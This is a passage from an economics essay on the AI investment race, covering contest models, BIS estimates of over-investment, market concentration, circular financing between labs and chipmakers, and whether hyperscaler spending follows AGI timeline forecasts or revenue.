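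Ødegaard and Zheng also found calmer outcomes. Someone can open with five cents and win, because everyone else expects a ruinous duel and stays out. With three bidders, the one in last place may keep retaking the lead until they fall too far behind, and all three can expect to keep some of the prize. Since the same rules allow both peace and escalation, they suggest that escalation in experiments may be a failure to coordinate and need not be irrational.

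Forecasts matter even during a bidding war. If the bidders learned that the dollar was worth only 50 cents, the one behind would still raise 80% of the time, so anyone watching a single round might think the news had made no difference. But the expected number of further bids would fall from nine to four.

AI companies resemble these bidders less than the popular comparison suggests. A bid in a dollar auction keeps its full value until the end, but servers become outdated, and a leading model soon loses most of its share of revenue, at least on OpenRouter. A lab that spent heavily in 2023 has little left from that spending except its staff, methods and customers. AI companies also earn money during the race by selling the use of their data centers.

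*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. In the model, achieving AGI could also cause a catastrophe. The companies race if the market is above a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

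### The BIS estimate of over-investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is the most direct attempt to apply contest theory to AI spending. It models AI companies that compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. Each company decides how much to invest based on its own expected revenue and ignores the revenue it would take from the others, so together they invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

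The benefits here depend on how productive AI turns out to be, whereas the prize in the Tullock example is fixed at 1,000. The companies pay for part of their investment with debt and with circular stakes, in which they finance one another. The boom can continue if AI proves very productive. Otherwise, companies that can't pay their debts have to sell AI hardware that few outsiders can use, and the low prices deepen everyone's losses.

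Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deal terms. Under assumptions that *The AI investment race* calls conservative, the companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. If demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract fewer additional purchases, they invest up to about three times the efficient amount. New capacity then adds little to total sales, so whoever builds it gains mostly at rivals' expense.

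If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, so the excess at that ratio would be about $240 billion. At three times the efficient level, it would be nearly $490 billion. These sums only illustrate the scale of the estimates, because the four companies aren't the whole industry and not all of their spending is for AI.

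Companies that commit early to get a head start make a bust more likely. Suppose two companies each spend 100 on equipment and expect 120 in revenue, but one owes 30 and the other owes 70. If revenue is only 60, the first can repay its lenders and the second can't. The more a company borrows to build before it knows how productive AI will be, the more productive AI must turn out to be for the company to survive. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, only strong productivity can sustain the boom, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust.

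The paper also traces the effects of one company's failure. Its lenders, suppliers and part-owners would take losses, and some of them might then fail as well. The danger is greater when the financial links are concentrated in a few companies. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that companies typically disclose little about the terms of these deals, so any model that relies on disclosed deals may be missing important ones.

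The working paper presents its author's views, not those of the BIS, but the annual report uses the same model in its warning about AI. It compares a future in which AI brings in all the expected revenue with one in which productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. Investment between 2025 and 2030 ranges from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. As competition pushes investment up, the companies' combined surplus shrinks, and in the second case it could become negative.

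The estimate of 1.5 is a model result, not a measurement of waste, because nobody can directly observe the efficient level of investment. It depends on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market. The BIS writes only that a perception of this kind may be driving part of the race. The model supports the claim that rivalry raises investment, but in the model revenue can still end the boom.

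### Whether only a few will win

The main reason to expect few winners is the cost of entry. Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, is concentrated mostly because of the fixed costs of compute, skilled staff and data. They cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by an average of 3.1-fold a year for 15 years.

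Fixed costs limit how many companies a contest can support. In the Tullock example, each of four companies expects a profit of 62.5 before any entry fee, but each of five would expect only 40. With an entry fee of 50, therefore, at most four companies can enter profitably. If the fee rose to 150 while the prize stayed at 1,000, only two could.

*Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies in a fiercely competitive market in October 2024 and left open whether a few of them would come to dominate. Since then, LM Arena ratings show that more developers have come close to the leaders. The potential reward has grown along with the cost of entry, and followers have learned to match older models with much less compute.

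Sales of AI models are much more concentrated than their ratings. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that three companies received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had led with 50% and Anthropic had 12%, so a leading position could be lost quickly.

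This reversal is surprising because businesses rarely switch model suppliers. In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. The most likely explanation is that when a market expands several-fold in two years, most of the spending is new, so a company can take the lead without persuading many customers to leave a rival. Once growth slows, customers' reluctance to switch would protect whichever company is ahead.

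Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think the most likely outcome is that businesses build AI so deeply into their software that established suppliers keep their position even when better alternatives appear, much as Google has in search. However, their scenarios assume that AI capabilities level off, and during 2026 they kept rising quickly. A business has more reason to go through a difficult switch when the newest model can do work that its current one can't.

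Falling prices limit what a dominant position is worth. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A company that led the market in late 2022 could not have kept charging for that model for long, so it had to keep offering something better.

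Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. According to the same Stanford report, the best of them trailed the best closed model by 8% in LM Arena's ratings in January 2024 and by only 1.7% in February 2025. Yet Menlo found that businesses used them for 11% of their AI work at the end of 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Even with a small share of the market, open-weight models can hold down the leading labs' profits, because customers who could switch to them can bargain for lower prices.

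Low-cost competitors may not slow the race. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) argues that companies such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek could reduce the reward for innovating by shortening the time in which an innovator earns monopoly profits, but could also push the leaders to compete harder to stay at the frontier. In contest terms, the prize gets smaller, but extra spending has more effect on who wins it.

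Cloud computing has more stable leaders. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The same three companies had led for years. They are already in the top group, so fear of exclusion explains their spending less well than that of Meta or a smaller lab. The three are competing for shares of a growing market, which the Tullock formula also covers.

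The evidence suggests that only a few labs win at any one time, and that none wins permanently. A lab that wins customers this year has to compete again next year, and each win brings perhaps a year or two of revenue. This contest depends less on whether full automation arrives in 2030 or 2040 than on how much customers will spend next year.

A lasting lead may still become possible. RAND, a research organization, models the conditions under which an early leader in AGI stays ahead permanently by using its AI widely and reinvesting the gains, and the conditions under which followers catch up. The model covers competing blocs of countries, not companies, but a lab that expected such a feedback loop within a few years would have reason to treat today's short leads as poor evidence of how much the eventual winner would gain.

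Prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply while cloud revenue has grown rapidly, as one would expect if demand is elastic. This favors the BIS paper's lower estimate of over-investment, 1.5, over its higher estimate of three. But some of the revenue growth came from better models rather than lower prices, because they attracted customers who would not have bought the old ones at any price.

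### Who benefits from the extra spending

Spending that companies regret can still be good for other people. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a method that beat its own film recommendations by at least 10%. Ødegaard and Zheng point out that the sponsor of such a contest benefits from every entrant's work, including the losers'. AI customers are in a similar position, since they get better models and lower prices from a race in which the companies may collectively lose money.

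In the market used earlier to explain deterrence, the price is 100 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs 40 to build and run. One company alone would supply 30 units, while four rivals would supply 48 in total.

| | One company | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Units supplied | 30 | 48 |
| Price | 70 | 52 |
| Combined profit | 900 | 576 |
| Customers' gain (what they would have paid, minus what they paid) | 450 | 1,152 |

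The four companies have built 1.6 times as much as would be best for them as a group, and have lost 324 in profit as a result. But customers have gained 702. The best amount for companies and customers together would be 60 units, which is more than the four are building.

The BIS's combined surplus, which could turn negative, is revenue minus investment and debt payments. It leaves out any benefit customers get beyond the price they pay. If the working paper's efficient level also leaves this out, the 1.5 figure measures how much the companies are overspending from their own point of view. The excess from society's point of view would then be smaller and might not exist.

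A large part of the money also goes to suppliers as profit. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia kept about 62 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit. A company that buys an Nvidia chip it never needed loses the whole price, but most of that money goes to Nvidia's shareholders. Society loses the labor, materials and research behind the chip, worth perhaps 38 cents on the dollar, and anything more useful the same factories could have made.

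The argument works best for capacity that people use. Customers gain nothing from an empty data center, and little from a training run that only repeats what another lab has done. If the AI boom fails, they may also benefit less from what it leaves behind than they did after earlier failed booms. Kshirsagar and Chen note that after the telecom bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived equipment at fire-sale prices, whereas surplus AI chips would soon be out of date. Buildings and power connections would last longer, but they make up less of the investment.

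Competition can make models cheaper for customers, but some of its costs fall on other people. The BIS reports that demand for computing power is already putting pressure on electricity prices, which can raise heating bills even for households that don't use AI.

Less competition would not be an obvious remedy. If the four rivals in the example merged, they would stop overspending and recover their 324 in lost profit, but their customers would lose more than twice that amount. BIS's *Progress and peril*, the annual report chapter that warns about over-investment, also recommends competition policy so that the gains from AI don't go to just a few companies.

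## How spending by one firm leads to more spending

Writing for Sequoia Capital in 2024, David Cahn described a cycle of escalation among Microsoft, Amazon and Google. He wrote that whenever Microsoft spends more, Amazon has a motive to keep up, and vice versa. Each increase is easy to justify because the companies can afford it, and "with more commitment comes more confidence".

Investment of this kind is self-reinforcing, meaning that it creates reasons or means for further investment. Investment is forecast-insensitive if it would change little when people revised their forecasts of AI. A model with two firms shows that investment can be self-reinforcing without being forecast-insensitive.

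### Two firms that react to each other

Suppose each firm sets its spending *x* by looking at its rival's spending *y* and at a forecast *F* of the revenue AI will bring:

$$x = a + b\,y + cF$$

The firm adds *b* for every dollar its rival spends and *c* for every dollar of forecast revenue, while *a* covers everything else. If the two firms are alike, both settle at

$$x=\frac{a+cF}{1-b}$$

Let *a* be 20, *b* 0.6, *c* 0.2 and the forecast 100. Each firm then spends 100. If they ignored each other, each would spend 40.

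If the forecast now falls to 80, each firm cuts its spending by 4 because it expects less revenue. Each then responds to its rival's cut by cutting another 2.4, then 1.44, and so on until both spend 90. The total cut is 10, or 2.5 times the original 4, so rivalry amplifies bad news as much as good news.

Rivalry does not change the percentage cut here. Two firms that ignored each other would reduce spending from 40 to 36, which is also a 10% cut. The percentage depends on how much of the spending rests on the forecast, which is half in this example. Spending would be insensitive to forecasts if *a* were large or *c* small, but a high *b* does not make either of these true.

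The multiplier gets very large as *b* approaches 1. It is 10 when *b* is 0.9. When *b* is 1, spending grows until the firms run out of money, chips or power. Adding rivals also raises the multiplier. Four firms that each add 20 cents for every dollar spent by each of the other three behave like two firms with a *b* of 0.6.

### What would keep spending from falling

Contracts can set a minimum for a firm's spending. If each firm had committed to spending at least 80, its spending would fall with the forecast until the forecast reached 60, then stay at 80 even if the forecast fell further. One firm's commitment also keeps its rival's spending higher. With a forecast of zero, two uncommitted firms would spend 50 each, but if one of them had to spend 80, the other would spend 68 to keep up.

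Anthropic's minimum payments work this way for as long as it can pay them. Some other floors are less firm, since long data center leases can contain exit clauses, according to the BIS's warning about AI as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Every floor also falls as contracts run out unless companies sign new ones, which depends on their forecasts.

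Spending could also stay high if companies based their forecasts partly on each other's. Suppose each firm works out its rival's forecast from the rival's latest budget and gives it some weight alongside its own evidence. The evidence then worsens from 100 to 80, as before, and the firms revise their budgets every quarter.

| Share of the forecast copied from the rival | Cut after one year | Quarters until half the cut is made | Eventual cut |
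|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Half | 5.9 | 4 | 10 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| All | 0 | never | 0 |

Copying delays the cut in spending, and prevents it only if nobody looks at the evidence. But a delay of several years could easily make firms look indifferent to forecasts.

Copying also makes the firms more vulnerable to each other's mistakes. Suppose one firm permanently cuts its budget by 1 for a reason of its own, and its rival takes this as bad news about AI. If both copy nine-tenths of their forecasts, the first firm ends up spending almost 13 less and the second 12 less. Without copying, they would spend 1.6 and 0.9 less. An industry like this could ignore years of disappointing evidence and then cut spending because one large company did.

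### How strongly the hyperscalers react

No published study appears to have estimated *b* for the hyperscalers, so the 0.6 is only an illustration. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began to raise AI-related capital spending substantially in 2023, while Apple stayed cautious. This pattern is consistent with firms copying each other, but also with firms responding independently to the same demand.

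To separate the two, a researcher would need an event that changed one company's spending but not the others' prospects. Late deliveries, like those that held down Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026, may meet that condition, but Amazon has little reason to respond to a delay if it knows that Microsoft's plans haven't changed.

Investors who agree that rivalry matters can still disagree about *b*. Eiswert, writing for the asset manager T. Rowe Price, argues that aggressive investment is the best strategy for a hyperscaler whatever its competitors do. Taken literally, this means *b* is close to zero, because a company that would invest anyway isn't reacting to its competitors. Cahn's account requires a high *b*, so one company's spending cut would lead others to cut theirs, which wouldn't happen if Eiswert is right.

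### More compute, better models, shorter timelines

The forecast may also depend on spending. A lab buys compute and trains a better model, people start to expect advanced AI sooner, investors put in more money, and the lab buys more compute. If each extra dollar of spending raised the forecast by a dollar, the multiplier in the example would double from 2.5 to 5. The same bad news would then cut spending by 20 instead of 10.

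How quickly models improve depends on how fast compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a tenfold increase in training compute reduced a model's prediction error by roughly 11%. To reduce it by another 11%, a lab needs another tenfold increase.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply similar reasoning to the length of the tasks AI can complete. They argue that this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, partly because labs need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute grew half as fast, task length would take twice as long to double. Keeping spending high without increasing it would therefore slow progress, which would make investors less willing to pay for the next increase.

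Because of this loop, a forecast can help make itself come true. Suppose a certain level of AI requires 1,000 times today's training compute. If investors expect it in five years and pay for compute to quadruple every year, it will arrive in five years. If they expect it in 17 years and pay for growth of only 50% a year, it will arrive in 17, and in either case they would think they had forecast well.

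But investors can't make every forecast date come true by believing in it. If that level of capability takes a million times today's compute, five years of quadrupling compute every year will give them about a thousandth of what they need, and they may not be willing to keep spending. Even if AI reaches the forecast capability, it may not earn the revenue investors expected when they funded it.

A leader's success also helps its followers raise money, so the loop need not favor the company that starts it. Spending can keep leading to more spending across the industry even if rivals erode an early lead in AGI, which is one of the two outcomes that RAND considers.

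### Scarce chips, power and land

When Amazon reserves chips or a grid connection, it leaves less for Microsoft. That could raise or lower Microsoft's spending, since Microsoft might buy less because prices are higher or order sooner because the queue is longer.

A longer queue can greatly increase orders even when buyers expect no more demand than before. A company that plans to expand its capacity by 40% a year and waits one year for delivery needs outstanding orders equal to 40% of its present capacity. If the wait lengthens to 18 months, it needs orders for 66% and has to place the additional ones right away. If the supplier can't expand production to meet this surge, everyone's wait gets even longer. Once the wait returns to a year, the company has six months' worth of excess orders and can stop buying for a while, which the supplier may mistake for a collapse in demand.

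Spending by AI firms also leads their suppliers to spend. Nvidia has to order memory and other components more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*. By mid-2026 it had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity, almost three times its revenue for the quarter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*.

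Buyers are also getting involved further up the supply chain. Microsoft's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) shows that others owed the company $27.8 billion in June 2026 under arrangements to help with buying server components, up from $8.2 billion a year earlier. The amount owed grew much faster than Microsoft's cash spending on property and equipment, which rose by 80% over the same year. One likely reason is that Microsoft wanted to secure scarce parts, though higher component prices would also raise the figure.

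Nvidia has also begun reserving sites. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured land, power and building shells for 4.25 gigawatts of computing at the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, with an option on another 3.75 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026). Only Nvidia equipment can go into that secured space, so competing chipmakers have to find other sites.

New supply weakens this loop, but it takes time to build. The campus's developer, SB Energy, and its backer SoftBank plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of new generation for the site. The first 800 megawatts of computing should open in 2028, mostly using existing grid equipment, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines.

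Canceled orders would break the loop much faster. Nvidia has warned investors that it could be left with excess inventory and cancellation penalties if customers scaled back, and has said that past mismatches between supply and demand "significantly harmed" its results. Nvidia has $279 billion of commitments, so it has a strong interest in making sure its customers can pay.

### Following the money in a circular deal

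*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that circular financing changes an investor's interests. An ordinary venture capitalist presses a lab to keep its computing bills down, but a hyperscaler that owns part of the lab also earns revenue from those bills.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are the easiest to follow because Microsoft disclosed them in its accounts for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish report on those accounts, gives the main figures. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion, had paid $11.9 billion of it, and owned 27% of the company. OpenAI had pledged to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI during the year, including its share of OpenAI's own sales, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion.

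The pledge then helped to justify more building. Microsoft's backlog of business contracts rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last three months of 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI's pledge, announced during those months, is larger than the whole increase. A backlog this large is a good argument for new data centers, some of which will serve OpenAI.

But Microsoft can't have been paying for most of its own sales to OpenAI. It paid the $11.9 billion over several years. Even if it had paid all the money in that one year, and OpenAI had spent it all on Azure, that would have covered less than half of the $24.1 billion. The rest came from OpenAI's customers and its other investors, some of whom also sell to it. OpenAI accounted for only about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue.

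Anthropic has become less dependent on investors to pay for computing. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so at least half of that money had to come from investors or lenders. A year later these costs were 55% of revenue. Revenue from customers could now cover them, although Anthropic still had staff to pay and much larger commitments ahead.

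Whether circular financing increases total spending depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it all on Nvidia chips, which cost Nvidia $3.8 billion to develop and make. If another customer was waiting for the same chips, the stake cost Nvidia the full $10 billion, because it could have sold the chips for that much in cash. During a shortage, such deals mostly affect who gets the chips. They would add to sales once other buyers became hard to find, but a stake in a lab would probably be worth less then.

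For the Ohio campus, Nvidia provided a guarantee instead of investing in the customer. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, denied that the deal was circular: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Huang is right about the cash, since Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI defaulted. But the guarantee helps SB Energy borrow the money for a site that Nvidia will equip, so Nvidia is still using its credit to make a sale possible.

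OpenAI would need far more than the guarantee to fill the site. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia puts the total cost at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost $213 billion to $255 billion. Nvidia expects OpenAI to pay for its expansion by reinvesting future revenue, so this loop would fail if OpenAI's customers spent too little.

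Some of the financing terms would make a setback worse. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose funding as well as income if sales are weak. The Broadcom notes that pay for Anthropic's chips carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. This leaves more money for compute now, but the debt would grow by 54% if left unpaid for five years.

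If the hyperscalers cut spending, construction firms, chipmakers, labs and the private funds that lend to them would all lose income at once. Lichtenberg reports that the BIS considers the construction and engineering firms especially weak.

### Share prices

A company whose shares are worth more can raise the same money by selling less of itself. A lab worth $100 billion that needs another $10 billion must give new investors 9% of the company. At a value of $200 billion, it gives up less than 5%. If the new money pays for compute that makes the lab look more valuable, the lab can raise the same amount in the next round by giving up an even smaller share.

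Under OpenAI's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, buying chips could help OpenAI pay for more of them. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment*, OpenAI would buy about $90 billion of AMD's chips and get the right to buy millions of AMD shares at a discount. If the share price rises, OpenAI can sell those shares and spend the money on more chips, which would increase AMD's sales. If the price falls, OpenAI has to find the money elsewhere.

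Investors welcomed such deals in 2025. AMD's market value rose by $63 billion on news of its agreement, and Oracle's by $244 billion after OpenAI promised it about $300 billion of business. Even if Oracle kept a third of that as profit, the contract would be worth less than $100 billion. Investors must have been counting on much more business to follow.

The biggest spenders depend much less on their share prices. In its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft issued no new long-term debt and spent $48.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks. A high share price makes buybacks more expensive. Microsoft does benefit somewhat from OpenAI's valuation, since gains on that investment added $7.6 billion to its net income in a single quarter, according to Microsoft's *Performance*. But these were accounting gains, which can't pay for a data center unless Microsoft sells the stake.

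Cheap capital also has a limited effect on whether a data center pays. In a simplified condition from *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), yearly AI revenue has to satisfy

$$\text{Revenue}\ge\frac{\text{CapEx}}{L}+\text{Opex}+rK$$

where *L* is the equipment's useful life in years, *Opex* the yearly running cost, *K* the capital invested and *r* the cost of that capital. Take $100 billion of equipment that lasts six years and costs $10 billion a year to run. If capital costs 10%, the owner needs $36.7 billion of revenue a year. At 6%, it needs $32.7 billion, or 11% less. But if the equipment lasts only four years, the figure at 10% rises to $45 billion. A stock market boom would not make up for chips becoming outdated that much sooner.

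Nvidia's shares rose by 4% in September 2025 after it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, even though the plan was only a letter of intent. The companies still hadn't signed a final agreement in December. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026).

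In July 2026, news reports said that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. This time Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day. The guarantee it signed in August was for $105 billion. Nvidia may have had other reasons to settle on less, but the fall had shown that more support for OpenAI could now lower its share price.

Nvidia, meanwhile, plans financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and three other firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. This is less circular, because outsiders would supply the money and take many of the losses, but it would also make Nvidia's sales depend more on their confidence in AI. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) describes investors, lenders and suppliers as having expanded together, so a loss of confidence in one group could soon affect the others.

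### Being wrong together

Managers may follow their peers even when they privately disagree. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) attributes this to managers' concern for their reputations. Able managers tend to see the same information, so when it misleads them, they make the same mistake. A manager who is wrong therefore looks less incompetent if others were wrong too, because they may all have been unlucky.

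An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all read the market the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the others are only guessing. If observers assume that two managers decided independently, this is how likely they should think it is that the first manager is able:

| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
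|---|---|---|
| The first manager was right | 65% | 53% |
| The first manager was wrong | 13% | 46% |

A manager who copies a peer ends up with a reputation of 65% if the peer is right and 46% if the peer is wrong. One who does the opposite ends up at 13% if the peer is right and 53% if the peer is wrong. A manager who cares only about reputation should therefore go against a peer only when at least 88% sure that the peer is wrong. This kind of herding would produce the copied forecasts that delay a cut in spending.

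There is no direct evidence that AI executives think this way, and some have less reason to. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can't easily be dismissed for an unpopular decision. Hired executives are more exposed, and a chief executive who had refused to build in 2024 would have struggled to explain the lost cloud sales in 2026. However, avoiding those lost sales would also have been a good business reason to build.

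Apple's managers have taken the risk described in the model. If the AI build-out pays off for the companies that joined it, Apple's managers may turn out to have been almost alone in being wrong. If it fails, they will have been right, but in the example, being right almost alone does less for a manager's reputation than being right with everyone else.

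## Whether investment holds up when forecasts change

Between January 2025 and November 2026, prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI later and then earlier again, while the largest companies kept publishing their spending plans. Comparing the forecasts with the plans gives a rough test of whether AI investment is "forecast-insensitive", which can mean three different things.

- Companies ignore capability timelines. A company would refute this if it ordered less because people came to expect advanced AI later, while its expected sales stayed the same.
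- Companies ignore revenue forecasts. A company would refute this if it ordered less because it expected fewer sales.
- Companies keep spending after their forecasts prove wrong. Nobody can test this until a forecast fails. A company would refute it if it had machines standing idle and stopped ordering more as soon as its contracts allowed.

A company can ignore forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and still follow revenue forecasts closely. An executive who thinks advanced AI is 15 years away may double the budget because customers are waiting.

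All three claims are about orders. Data centers take so long to build that much of a company's spending this quarter follows from decisions it made last year or earlier. New leases and letters of intent change sooner than spending does.

### The DeepSeek shock

In late January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed well enough to make investors doubt whether American companies needed such large budgets. Within two weeks, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had forecast more than $320 billion in spending for 2025, up from $246 billion in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Even the bank UBS, which didn't think DeepSeek changed much, had expected only $280 billion.

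*Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025) lists spending plans by company. Amazon budgeted $105 billion, 35% more than the year before. Alphabet planned to increase spending from $52.5 billion to $75 billion, and Meta from $39.2 billion to $65 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce overall spending.

A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) was too quick to treat these budgets as a definitive answer. Meta had set its figure a few days before the shock and only repeated it afterward, as MarketBeat (2025) noted. Two weeks is also very little time to redesign a building program.

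It also wasn't clear that the news was bad for anyone selling compute. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by 75%, about as much as UBS thought training costs were already falling each year. The world then needs more chips only if people use AI more than four times as much, which is roughly what Jassy was betting on. The DeepSeek episode is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to a worse forecast, because they didn't think theirs had got worse.

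### Longer timelines and larger budgets

A better test came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had thought 2025 might bring a sudden jump in AI progress, and GPT-5 wasn't one. AI was improving faster than it had in 2024, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. The estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

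Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027* with colleagues, shifted their forecasts in the same direction. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

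| Date | Forecast | Capital expenditure of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| January to February 2025 | Kokotajlo moves from 2027 to 2028 | over $320 billion planned for 2025 |
| July to September 2025 | Kokotajlo moves to the end of 2029, Lifland from 2031 to 2033 | about $114 billion spent in the quarter |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo is at December 2030, Lifland at January 2035 | over $640 billion planned for 2026 |
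| April to July 2026 | Both move about a year and a half earlier | $720–745 billion planned for 2026 |
| October to November 2026 | Both expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 |

In January 2026, when both forecasters' dates were close to their latest, the companies announced their largest budgets yet. Over a year, Kokotajlo's date had moved from a little over three years away to almost five. In the contest described earlier, moving the prize from three years away to five cuts yearly spending by 46%, but the companies doubled their yearly spending.

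Meanwhile, the companies' revenue forecasts were rising. In October 2025 Microsoft had $392 billion in orders from business customers and expected to be short of capacity until at least mid-2026, according to Converge Digest. The second half of 2025 is unusually informative because revenue forecasts and forecasts of advanced AI's arrival moved in opposite directions, and investment moved with the revenue forecasts.

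The comparison is limited because Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt don't set anyone's budget. Executives may never have believed that AGI would arrive by 2028, or may have kept believing it after August 2025. But the comparison does rule out the idea that the best-known public forecasts steer spending from one year to the next.

The forecasts of 2026 don't help separate investment driven by forecasts from investment driven by sales, because both improved together. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving its forecast dates earlier, mostly faster progress at long programming tasks. It also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled the estimated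 chance of full automation by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a wider panel of experts and skilled forecasters also raised its expectations of AI between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026. A company that raised its budget that summer could have been responding to the forecasts, to the sales or to both.

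The largest forecast revision came too late to affect the four companies' published plans, since all four had reported by the end of October. On November 10, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI company would probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. If the companies raise their spending plans in early 2027 by more than their order books explain, capability timelines will look more important than they have so far.

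### Why the 2026 total rose and then slipped

The planned totals for 2026 in the table, which Fitzgerald compiled, rose by 12% or more between January and July, then fell slightly in October. Microsoft accounts for the whole cut, and its figures are hard to compare, so the fall may not mean that enthusiasm had begun to cool.

The January total includes an outside estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. The July total includes the company's own figure of $175 billion, which was lowered by an accounting change. On the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), Amy Hood said the company would now assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases would count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure. Its plans for calendar 2026 were otherwise unchanged.

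In October Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast again, to $170 billion, because some of its contracts for extra computing from outside suppliers slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). The suppliers are probably specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. One such company, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

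The three companies other than Microsoft planned to spend $490 billion to $520 billion in January, $545 billion to $570 billion in July and $550 billion to $570 billion in October. So the October cut is not evidence that anyone had become less optimistic. The increases do not reflect optimism alone, since Hood said that higher component prices had raised Microsoft's spending, which means some of the extra money is buying the same machines.

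### The case that demand explains it

The simplest explanation for the spending is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply, so the companies build more. This explanation doesn't depend on rivalry or sunk costs.

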